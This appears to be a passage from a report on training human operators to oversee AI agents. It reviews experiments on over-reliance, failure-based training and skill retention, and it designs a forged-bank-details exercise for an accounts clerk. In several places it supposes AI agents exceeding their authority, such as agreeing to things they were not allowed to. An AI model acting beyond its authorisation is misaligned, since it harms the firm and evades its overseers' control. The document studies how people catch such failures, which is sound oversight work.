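Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year high school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce over-reliance, but students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. It seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT's answers without helping them tell which ones were wrong.

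A longer lesson with exercises did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned why language models produce wrong answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply and revising the prompt. Two days later they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

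| Behaviour | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used a poor suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group rejected more poor prompts without reliably rejecting more good ones, which is the pattern a firm would want. The evidence for this selectivity is weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference between the two effects could easily be chance. The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's replies are better evidence, because they tracked the quality of the prompt more closely in the workshop group. The workshop did not rehearse the science problems, so the pupils had applied something they learned on other topics.

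The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Rejecting a vague prompt is also a different skill from spotting a wrong answer that looks right. Together, the two school studies suggest that practice in judging output helps more than reading about it, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

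Neither study involved people at work, so any application to the clerk is an extrapolation. The clerk has a large advantage over the students with the puzzles because the delivery note usually settles the question. Suspicion may lead a student who can't solve the puzzle to reject a right answer, but the clerk will mostly just spend two minutes checking.

Asking staff after a course how well they understand AI may not show whether they will over-rely on it, because people can know a lot about language models and still not notice when one is wrong. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own attitudes and habits did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), a pilot study of computer science students, also found no correlation between self-reported AI literacy and how students relied on AI.

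### Practising on a system's errors

If general lessons are too vague, showing people a particular system's mistakes should help. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people recruited online. Participants read hotel reviews and judged whether a real guest had written each one. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing an AI system's verdict, with the words that had influenced it highlighted. The AI was right on eight reviews out of ten.

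Between two batches of ten reviews, three of the four groups did guided practice. For each of eight reviews, they corrected the highlighting, decided whether the AI's verdict was right and then saw the answer. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

The practice did not help. Among those who did it, average accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They became less willing to take good advice. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, down from 38% before the practice. They also got no better at resisting bad advice. When the AI was wrong and their first answer was right, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%.

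The practice may not have caused this. The changes in the practice groups did not differ significantly from those in the group without feedback, and sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness could be part of the explanation. Still, the expected improvement did not appear in the experiment.

Two features of the design may explain why. The AI was wrong in half of the practice cases but only a fifth of the other cases, so the practice made it look worse than it was. Participants also underrated the AI from the start, guessing that it had been right on about 5.8 out of ten reviews. They needed to learn when to trust it more, and a lesson focused on its failures was poorly suited to teaching that.

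A firm could easily make the same mistake. If the clerk practises on twelve invoices and the agents got six of them wrong, the clerk may come to expect too many errors. The trainer should give the real error rate alongside the exercise and include cases where the agents were right but a sensible person would have doubted them. It would also help to find out beforehand whether this clerk tends to accept or reject too much of the agents' work.

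### Finding out what to teach

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built lessons from records of how people had used an AI system. They looked for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it would have helped.

1. Collect decisions. For each case, the researchers need the right answer, the AI's answer, a person's answer without the AI, and whether people chose to use the AI when they had it.
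2. Find regions where people's habits cost them accuracy. A program converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and searches for a cluster in which one rule ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would prevent the most errors. It adds clusters one at a time, each judged by what it contributes beyond the rules already found.
3. Describe each region in words. A language model reads descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside it and writes a summary. The program then finds the outside case that fits the summary best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model revises the summary to take account of both.
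4. Teach each region through an example. The learner answers one case with the AI's output on screen and finds out whether they and the AI were right. The learner then sees the description of the region, the rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and more cases like it. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.
5. Test the learner on new cases.

The quantity that the program maximises in step 2 is the gain

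*G* = Σ [loss(*current decision*) − loss(*decision under the rule*)],

summed over the cases in the region. With the simplest measure of loss, an error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. Suppose clerks currently accept all 80 foreign-currency matches, 12 of which are wrong, and would make 3 errors if they matched those invoices by hand. The rule "match these yourself" then has a gain of 12 − 3 = 9. The program also requires a region to be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases to call for the same action, since otherwise the rule would be hard to learn or of little use. The gain ignores the time people spend, which a firm would want to count as well.

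Step 3 matters because people learn the wrong rule from a vague description. In one example, the region consisted of pictures of empty highways at night. The first summary mentioned highways, night and weather but not the absence of cars. After the program found a picture of a busy city street that resembled the summary, the model added that the road was clear. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, learners had to work out such descriptions themselves. Only half got them right, and those who did performed significantly better.

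The researchers tried the method on two tasks with people recruited online. In one, participants decided whether blurred road pictures contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Every participant first read a card describing the AI, so the experiment measures what the lessons added to a written description of its limits. The traffic-light card, for example, gave the AI's accuracy as 90% for pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62% for one to four and 86% for none. Some participants also saw the relevant rule on screen during the test.

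| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and on-screen rules | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With on-screen rules only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over the card alone, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who took the lessons also did better than both people working alone and the AI working alone, which is rare in such experiments. On the questions, the lessons made no difference, and on-screen rules without lessons seemed to reduce accuracy by about 5 points, though this could be chance (corrected *p* = 0.10).

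Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed on the questions because the AI was much more accurate than the participants, and because its written explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already gave participants a cue for when to distrust it. If that is right, lessons are most useful when people and the AI are about equally good but at different cases, and when nothing on the screen indicates when the AI is wrong. The clerk's situation fits the second condition well, but how well it fits the first depends on how much matching skill the clerk has kept.

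The traffic-light result is also weaker evidence on over-reliance than it appears. The researchers reported accuracy and how often people pressed the button to use the AI's answer, but not how often they accepted wrong answers. Participants who took the lessons pressed the button more often (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%), so they may have improved largely by trusting the AI in cases where they had wrongly ignored it. Another group practised with feedback on cases selected by a different program, without descriptions of the regions, and reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for those who took the lessons. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment can't show that the descriptions caused the improvement.

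An accounts office would need a few thousand past invoices with confirmed outcomes, and some clerks willing to match a share of them without the agents. A firm without these could use the same lesson structure and pick regions by hand from its error log, but it would risk teaching only the errors somebody had already noticed.

### Physicians who had already had training

Longer training does not eliminate over-reliance. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside the usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians,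 the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed set. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted difference on the three altered cases was about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

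The trial shows that wrong advice still affected physicians after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken the course. To measure that, the researchers would have needed untrained physicians too, some with correct and some with flawed recommendations. The benefit of the training would then be

(loss from flawed advice without training) − (loss from flawed advice with training).

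The published result doesn't show whether the course helped. Trained physicians lost 14 points, but untrained physicians might have lost 25, which would mean the course prevented almost half of the loss, or they might also have lost 14, which would mean it prevented none.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much of the 14-point difference came from misleading advice harming one group. Some of it may have come from correct advice helping the other group do better than its members could alone.

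*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, with 60 participants, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72, also recruited only physicians with AI training. That is understandable, since few hospitals would want untrained staff relying on a chatbot, but without an untrained group these trials can't show whether the courses helped.

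### When the briefing goes out of date

A description of an agent's limits covers one version of the system. Suppose the clerk's agents still make 20 errors in 1,000 matches after the model change in June, but most now come from confusing similar company names and none involve a foreign currency or a part delivery. A clerk who follows the March briefing and checks 100 foreign-currency or part-delivery invoices will find no errors, while a clerk who checks 100 invoices at random will find about 2. Specific knowledge is therefore more useful than a general warning while it is current, but can be less useful once it is out of date.

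The clerk may not notice, because finding no errors looks like good news. The firm won't always know that something has changed, either. Richard and colleagues distinguish between the model, the agent (which also includes memory, tools and the software that coordinates them) and the deployed system (which also includes other agents and people). A change at any of these levels can produce new failures. For example, an agent that keeps a memory of past work can behave differently from one week to the next without anyone updating it.

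Richard and colleagues also point out that people can adjust their reliance properly only against a defined baseline of performance. For the clerk's firm, that means keeping the 1,000 hand-checked invoices and running the agents on them again after every change it knows about, and at set intervals to catch changes it doesn't. Even if the new model makes no mistakes on the 80 foreign-currency invoices, its true error rate on such invoices could still be nearly 4%. The old test set may also contain few companies with similar names, so the firm needs to add fresh invoices to catch new kinds of error.

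Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions and a named owner for uncertainty that testing can't remove, so the briefing has both. Someone also needs to tell the clerk that the currency warning no longer applies, because just leaving it off a new page may not change a habit of several months.

### Evidence from operators of agents

All of these experiments tested people who received one answer or recommendation at a time. There appears to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 that trained operators of AI agents and compared them with untrained operators, although the field is new and one could have been missed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found no training materials explicitly devoted to teams of people and AI, and listed the effect of training on trust as an open research question.

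Results from studies of single AI answers may not carry over to agents. A rule such as "ignore the AI on busy streets at night" works because the person sees the picture before deciding. An agent's error may occur in the ninth of thirty steps, and the operator may first see it as a line in a summary. Knowing that agents sometimes exceed their authority helps only if the operator also knows which record would show it and has time to check that record. Operator training would therefore have to cover where to find the evidence as well as which cases to doubt, and perhaps let operators experience failures in practice.

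*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how 36 people oversaw a coding agent during programming tasks, but did not train them. The agent either produced a correct solution, introduced a plausible defect with no outward sign of failure, or introduced a defect that caused a visible failure. A follow-up could use the same set-up to test whether training reduces over-reliance, by briefing a random half of the participants on the agent's limits and counting both the defects each group accepts and the correct solutions each group rejects. The defects without a visible failure would test the briefing best, because nothing else would prompt the operator to look for them.

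## What can simulated failures teach operators?

The written briefing warns the clerk that agents may agree to things without the authority to do so. In an exercise, the clerk might approve an agent's request in a copy of the accounts system and learn half an hour later that €38,400 would have gone to a thief. Experiments suggest that people check more after an experience like this than after a warning, though mainly for the kind of failure they experienced.

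### Being warned and being caught out

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared the two in an experiment published in 2008. The 24 participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within set limits. When something went wrong, such as a blocked valve, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended what to do. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it. The researchers logged the clicks, so they could measure complacency directly by how little people checked before accepting a diagnosis.

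Both groups were warned that the aid could fail. During training, one group used an aid that was always right, while the other group's aid gave some wrong diagnoses. In the later test, the group that had seen wrong diagnoses checked significantly more of the readings, though still not all of them.

The training did not prevent all errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants in the 2008 experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis during the test. That figure covers both groups, so it doesn't show how many errors the training prevented. Most of those who accepted the diagnosis had checked too little. Only a minority of the people who had opened every reading they needed accepted it.

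Manzey and colleagues explain the effect with two feedback loops. In the first, a run of successes gradually makes operators complacent. A failure triggers the second, which reduces complacency more strongly than successes build it. A warning doesn't break the first loop, because nothing bad happens to people who ignore it. Having accepted a wrong diagnosis may also help operators, because they then know how convincing one looks.

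The effect is narrower than a firm might hope. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same simulation but tested a different failure, in which the aid raised no alarm. During an hour of training, half the participants worked with an aid that missed two faults out of ten. The others were only warned that it could fail. Everyone then supervised the plant for 100 minutes.

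| Failure during the test | Warning only | Warning and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

People who had experienced missed alarms watched the plant more closely, but were no better at questioning a diagnosis. The earlier training with wrong diagnoses made people check what the aid told them, but not watch more closely when it reported nothing. If this holds for agents, an exercise on forged bank details won't teach the clerk to look for duplicate invoices that no agent has flagged, and the firm will have to train for each important kind of failure separately.

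By the second missed alarm, the warned group did almost as well as the trained group (second row of the table), apparently because they had learned the same lesson from the first one. Operators may therefore learn from their first real failure that they need to check, even without an exercise, but an exercise lets them have that failure where it does no harm. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough.

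These results seem to conflict with the hotel-review experiment by He and colleagues, in which practice on an AI system's errors didn't help people resist bad advice. One difference is that the plant's readings showed whether a diagnosis was right, while nothing in a hotel review settles whether a real guest wrote it. Experiencing a failure seems to make people check more, which helps only if they have conclusive evidence to check. The clerk can usually get it from a delivery note or by calling the supplier.

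### What changes after the first failure

Manzey and colleagues followed the effect over a longer session with 88 engineering students. All had learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that the students were also told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before another wrong one.

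At the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not yet seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. All the students had received a warning, so it is striking that seeing one failure helped so much more, although the size of the benefit is uncertain with so few errors.

In the two-hour sessions, students who saw an early failure trusted the aid much less, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high throughout, at 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure. An operator who reports trusting the agents again may therefore still be checking them properly, so firms should measure checking directly.

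It is not known how long the effect lasts in a job. Manzey and colleagues note that complacency at work develops over months or years, while their experiment had to fit it into a couple of hours. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how often an exercise should be repeated.

More checking does not help people who look at the evidence without taking it in. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided about the final diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 5 had opened all the necessary readings, but 4 could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

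An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests a way to detect this. Students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, apparently because they had noticed that something didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their normal speed. A trainer could therefore also record how long the clerk spends on each document.

### Why expected failures are poor practice

People in an exercise usually know that something is about to go wrong. Airline pilots have the same problem, because regulations require standardised tests, and training for those tests can become just as predictable.

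*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) measured how surprise affects a skill that people have just practised. Twenty airline pilots recovered from several simulated stalls, repeating the last one until they got it right. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot then faced another stall twice, once after a warning and once by surprise. For the surprise stall, the researchers pretended that the next part of the session was about sensory illusions, then set off the stall while the pilot was looking away to rate how sick they felt.

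The same pilots followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the stall surprised them. Some of the difference may be due to the pilots looking away rather than to surprise, though operators will often be looking at something else when an agent fails, too. Landman and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, in which pilots responded more slowly to unexpected events and had trouble applying procedures they had learned. Unlike the later experiment, it did not check how surprised the pilots were.

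The Dutch researchers then tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty airline pilots practised 14 short flights in a simulated light aircraft, each with an engine or rudder failure. Ten of them knew in advance what would fail and repeated nearly identical flights. At the start of each pair of flights, the other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the fault, its timing and the wind kept changing. All twenty then took a surprise test in which one engine lost power and, later, the rudder lost most of its effect.

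Nine of the ten pilots who had varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. But when the surprise was a faulty airspeed reading, which neither group had practised, the groups did about equally well. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how this type of failure works, without making them better at handling surprises in general.

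During practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify each fault, so a trainer who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the wrong one. The groups were small and the test came soon after about half an hour of flying, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage lasts.

Applying this to an accounts office is an extrapolation. Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise, a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. A forged email will not startle the clerk, who has time to read it twice, but the deception still depends on the clerk expecting another routine request.

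Where an exercise begins also matters. Landman (2023) compared pilots who brought on a stall themselves, and so experienced its build-up, with pilots who began from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed. In a later surprise test, the first group responded less abruptly, although they felt more time pressure. They also seemed better at recognising the signs of a stall, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Negative transfer of training*, which appears to describe the same experiment, warns that stalls practised at one's own pace may differ too much from surprise stalls in operation. An exercise for the clerk should therefore let the mistake develop out of ordinary correspondence. If a screen announces "An agent has changed these bank details. What do you do?", the clerk gets no practice at noticing the mistake, which is the hardest part.

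### How to build an exercise

No study has tested a complete exercise of this kind for people who supervise AI agents. The steps below draw on the experiments above and on ordinary practice in simulation training.

1. Choose a failure from incident records. The firm's own log is the best source, followed by published collections such as the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted. The failure should be costly, and the operator should have been able to catch it from evidence available at the time. Otherwise the exercise teaches only that agents are dangerous.
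2. Copy the workflow. A replay shows a recorded run, so every trainee sees the same thing and the trainer can compare them, but the agents can't react to what the trainee does. In a sandbox, working agents run on copied data with no connection to the bank or to real mailboxes. They react, but may not make the intended mistake. One compromise is to replay the run up to the fault and switch to live agents afterwards.
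3. Hide the fault among normal work. The trainee should have other things to do and should handle plenty of correct output first.
4. Pause and ask about the situation. Endsley's freeze-probe method stops a simulation at a moment the trainee cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The trainer then compares the answers with the simulation's records.
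5. Require a takeover. Refusing a bad request takes one click, but the trainee must also find out what else the agent has done, limit the damage and carry on by hand.
6. Debrief. The trainee has to learn what the fault was and where the evidence could be found. In the missed-alarm training, participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter then told them how well they had done. Without this, someone who overlooks a fault has simply had another session in which the automation seemed to work.

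The freeze-probe has a drawback as a teaching tool, because asking about bank details prompts the trainee to think about them. Manzey and colleagues avoided this by asking only after participants had decided. A trainer can do the same, and can also pause the simulation when there is no fault, so that trainees can't treat a pause as a sign of one.

It is more important for a simulation to reproduce the effort of checking than the look of the software. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants opened more than 90% of the readings they needed, but those with the most automated aid often skipped checks that required them to intervene in the plant and watch the result. An exercise that displays the email, the supplier's record and the purchase order side by side would remove the work of finding them, which is the step the clerk is most likely to skip. The colours and menus can differ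 from the real software as long as finding the evidence takes as much work as it does on the job and the clerk is just as busy.

Beginners may still need a few predictable exercises to learn what a fault looks like. After that, the pilot results support varying the type of fault, the supplier and the timing, and including some sessions in which nothing goes wrong. The National Academies likewise suggest training teams with both accurate and inaccurate AI, perhaps through "perturbation training", in which the trainer disrupts a task so that the team has to adapt. They consider it unclear when such variety works better than drilling a standard routine. The clerk should practise the same routine for confirming new bank details in varied circumstances.

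A single fault is easiest to learn from, because the trainee can connect the evidence to the cause. Real failures often cause others. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, pilots had a written procedure for the trim fault, but the sensor failure behind it also set off many other alarms and false readings, so they had to diagnose several problems at once. Patriot crews interviewed by Drzymala and colleagues rated a related problem, attentional tunnelling (fixing on one piece of information and ignoring the rest), at 5 out of 8 for potential harm. Once the clerk can handle a forged email when it is the only problem, the trainer could send one on the same day that forty valid invoices are rejected.

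Most of the skills so far can be practised alone, but stopping a payment may involve the finance manager and someone who can switch off an agent. A team exercise shows whether each person knows who does what. The Patriot crews rated a poor grasp of one's own role at 6 out of 8, behind only poor knowledge of the system. Adding a second person does not by itself help catch wrong output, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. It makes sense to test each clerk alone first, because one alert colleague can catch an error that the rest of the team never checked for.

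### The forged email

Here is how the steps might look for the clerk. The figures are invented and the exercise is untested.

In the exercise, the firm pays a timber merchant every month and owes it €38,400 this Friday. A thief writes from an address that differs from the merchant's by one letter and says that the merchant has changed banks. An agent that writes to suppliers replies to the thief, gets an answer and asks the clerk to approve the new account, with the note "supplier confirmed new details". The firm's rule is to confirm every change by phoning the number already on file, which the trainer answers.

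During the session the clerk receives 12 approval requests. Two are genuine changes of bank details, one is the forged change, and the other nine are routine.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The trainer explains the task, gives the agents' real error rates and says that the session may or may not contain a fault. |
| 10–35 | The clerk handles requests and matches invoices. A genuine change of bank details arrives at minute 18. The trainer pauses the session at minute 25 to ask three questions about ordinary work. |
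| 35 | The forged change arrives between two routine requests. |
| 36–45 | Work continues, with the second genuine change at minute 40. |
| 45 | Once the clerk has decided on the forged change, the trainer blanks the screens and asks six questions. |
| 48 | If the clerk approved the change, the real merchant phones about a notice of new bank details that it never requested. If the clerk refused, an agent reports that the same sender has now written on behalf of a second supplier. |
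| 48–70 | The clerk limits the damage and finishes the payment run by hand. The bank's deadline is minute 70. |
| 70–90 | Trainer and clerk go through the record together. |

The six questions at minute 45 cover Endsley's three levels. Which suppliers' bank details did the agents ask to change? What address did the merchant's request come from? What evidence besides the agent's note supports the change? Does that evidence match the supplier's record? Which payments would go to the new account on Friday? Which of them could you still stop?

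The trainer compares the answers with the log. A clerk who never opened the email was complacent. One who opened it but gives the merchant's correct address missed the difference between the two addresses, and needs practice comparing them rather than a reminder to open emails.

| What the trainer scores | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| The forged change | The clerk refuses it or puts it on hold. |
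| Confirmation | The clerk phones the number on file about all three changes of bank details. |
| Harmless requests | The clerk wrongly refuses no more than one of the other 11. |
| Awareness | At least five of the six answers are right, including the sender's address. |
| Limiting the damage | Within five minutes of learning of the forgery, the clerk holds the merchant's payments and stops the two agents that write to suppliers, but leaves the matching agents running. |
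| Takeover | The clerk finishes the payment run by minute 70, and no money goes to a wrong account. |

The clerk has to pass all six. A clerk who refuses the forged change on a hunch, without phoning anyone, was lucky, and one who refuses everything has learned to distrust the agents but not to check them. The firm should try the exercise on a few experienced clerks first, because if they can't finish the payment run in 22 minutes, the deadline is unreasonable.

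A clerk who approves the simulated forgery can learn from the mistake, because this is the experience that changed how people checked in the Berlin experiments. The first attempt therefore shouldn't count towards anyone's appraisal.

Passing one exercise is weak evidence of a clerk's skill, since a clerk who would catch only 60% of such forgeries has a 60% chance of passing. Even if a clerk catches the forgery in three out of three different versions, their long-run rate could be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A few exercises can teach a skill and expose serious gaps, but they can't certify that a clerk is reliable.

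### Does the training carry over to work?

None of these failure-training experiments measured what people later did in their jobs. The Berlin experiments tested students within hours of training, in the same simulation. The Dutch studies tested working airline pilots, but also in the simulator and on the day they practised. The experiments found that experiencing failures, and practising them in varied forms, improves performance soon afterwards in a similar setting.

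The study of Boeing 747 pilots by Casner and colleagues is a little closer to workplace conditions, because the practice that didn't help pilots with instrument faults was part of their regular training. But that test also took place in a simulator.

A firm could measure whether the exercise carries over to live work. It could choose half of its clerks at random to do the exercise now and have the rest do it in three months. In between, it would record how often each group phones suppliers about new bank details. These calls are frequent enough to count, but real forgeries are too rare. If untrained clerks phone about 60% of the time, roughly 80 changes of bank details in each group would give the firm a good chance of detecting a rise to 80%. In practice it would need more, because each clerk tends to act the same way every time. To find out whether clerks also catch errors, the firm would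 need to hide test cases in live work.

Exercises can also make failures seem more common than they are, as the hotel-review practice may have done. In this exercise, one of the three changes of bank details is forged, while at work it might be one in 500. Some clerks may return to work too suspicious, but others will do well in the exercise and then relax at work, where nearly every request is genuine.

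Suppose the clerk gives every request a mental score for how suspicious it looks. Forged and genuine requests have scores that follow the same bell curve, except that the average for forgeries is two standard deviations higher. In the exercise, the clerk objects to anything above the midpoint between the two averages, which catches 84% of forgeries and holds up 16% of genuine requests. Holding up that many genuine requests is intolerable at work, so the clerk raises the threshold there until only 2% are held up. The clerk is still as good at telling the two apart, but now catches only 48% of forgeries.

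The exercise would be more like the job if it included sessions without any fault and penalised clerks for refusing good requests. A clerk who phones about every change, however genuine it looks, doesn't have to decide how suspicious a change must look before phoning. The exercise should therefore train the clerk to phone even when nothing seems wrong, which is why the two genuine changes count towards the score.

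## How often should operators retrain and work without the agent?

What the clerk learns in an exercise will fade like any other skill, so the firm has to choose among three ways to maintain it and decide how often to do so.

| Remedy | What the clerk does | What it should maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Refresher course | Spends half a day on the matching rules, the agents' current limits and a takeover exercise | Knowledge and procedures that daily work doesn't use |
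| Unaided practice | Matches invoices at set times without the agents | Skill at the underlying task |
| Temporary return | Takes over the matching for part of a normal working day, then hands it back | Attention to the agents' work afterwards |

An hour of matching invoices by hand could be either unaided practice or a temporary return to manual work. Unaided practice maintains a skill over months, so operators can do it in any quiet week with last year's invoices. A temporary return uses live invoices, and its benefit may begin to fade within the hour.

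### A short return to manual work

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a period of manual work makes people better monitors afterwards. Participants spent three half-hour sessions on the simulated flying task from the 1993 complacency experiment, in which they had to catch engine-gauge faults that an automated system missed. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, people took over only if they had been monitoring badly. A control group left the gauges to the automation throughout.

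Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), an interim US Navy report on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the size of the effect. For the first 40 minutes, every group caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. In the ten minutes after the automation resumed, the groups that had a period of manual control caught about 60%, compared with about 30% for the control group. The advantage shrank over the last half-hour. In a follow-up, participants took manual control twice, half an hour apart, and their detection rate stayed above its original level overall. Experienced pilots also improved, from a higher starting point.

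The ten minutes of manual work probably changed how people divided their attention, either by giving them an up-to-date picture of the engine or by reminding them how often things go wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it had only 18 participants. The manual work didn't restore a lost skill, because ten minutes is too short for that and these people hadn't lost one. In the 1993 experiment, participants caught more than 75% of the faults when they watched the gauges without automation.

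Later results are mixed. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave students manual periods of only five minutes, after about 20 minutes of automation. They caught more faults during those periods but were no better afterwards. Five minutes may be too short, or the original effect may be less dependable than it looked. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues found that people supervising perfectly reliable automation for 90 minutes looked at it less and less, and that planned manual sessions greatly reduced this decline. Looking more often doesn't guarantee catching more errors, though. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded from limited research that moving tasks between people and machines helped operators recognise automation failures.

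Switching too often harms performance. In another experiment in the Navy report, people could hand a tracking task to the automation for two minutes at a time. A preliminary analysis found that those who switched more often performed worse, although the effect seemed smaller when they chose the moment themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) also describes repeated switching as a long-term problem, because it burdens people each time they take control or give it up.

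Applying results from simulated flying to the clerk is an extrapolation. The clerk could reasonably match a batch of invoices by hand on the morning of the payment run, shortly before the most important checks, rather than switch between manual work and the agent all day.

### Spacing practice and recalling from memory

Briefly returning to work without the agent may refresh an operator's attention for an hour, but keeping a skill for months depends on how the firm spaces practice sessions and what people do in them.

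People remember more when they spread practice over several sessions than when they do the same amount in one go. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts after a gap and tested them later. The best gap depended on how long people had to remember the facts. It was about 20 to 40% of the delay for a test a week after the review, and about 5 to 10%, or roughly three to five weeks, for a test a year after it.

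Spacing out training also helps with practical skills. Moulton, Dubrowski and colleagues (2006), in *Teaching Surgical Skills*, trained 38 junior surgeons to join tiny blood vessels. Half had four sessions in one day, and the other half had one session a week for four weeks. A month after training, the weekly group did better on most measures, including an operation on a live rat. A firm that trains its operators for one full day a year would probably get better results by spreading out the same hours.

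Recalling something also strengthens the memory more than rereading it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later the rereaders did slightly better, recalling 81% against 75%. A week later the rereaders recalled 42%, while the students who had practised recall remembered 56%. Judging a refresher course by a test given right afterwards will therefore tend to favour rereading, even though people retain less that way.

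Both findings favour training the clerk in short, repeated sessions that begin with a problem. The trainer could give the clerk ten difficult invoices to decide on, and go through the rules and answers only after the clerk has finished. A second session might follow about a month later, and a third after a longer gap if the second went well. The clerk needs feedback because someone who recalls the wrong rule for part deliveries, and is never corrected, will have practised the wrong rule.

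None of these experiments tested the judgement of people who supervise agents. Spacing and recall have much stronger support than any particular timetable for operators, so a firm can adopt both principles with some confidence but has to work out the intervals itself.

### Calculating when retraining is due

A simple way to choose an interval is to assume that an unused skill falls quickly at first and then levels off:

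*S*(*t*) = *S*∞ + (*S*₀ − *S*∞)e^(−*t*/τ).

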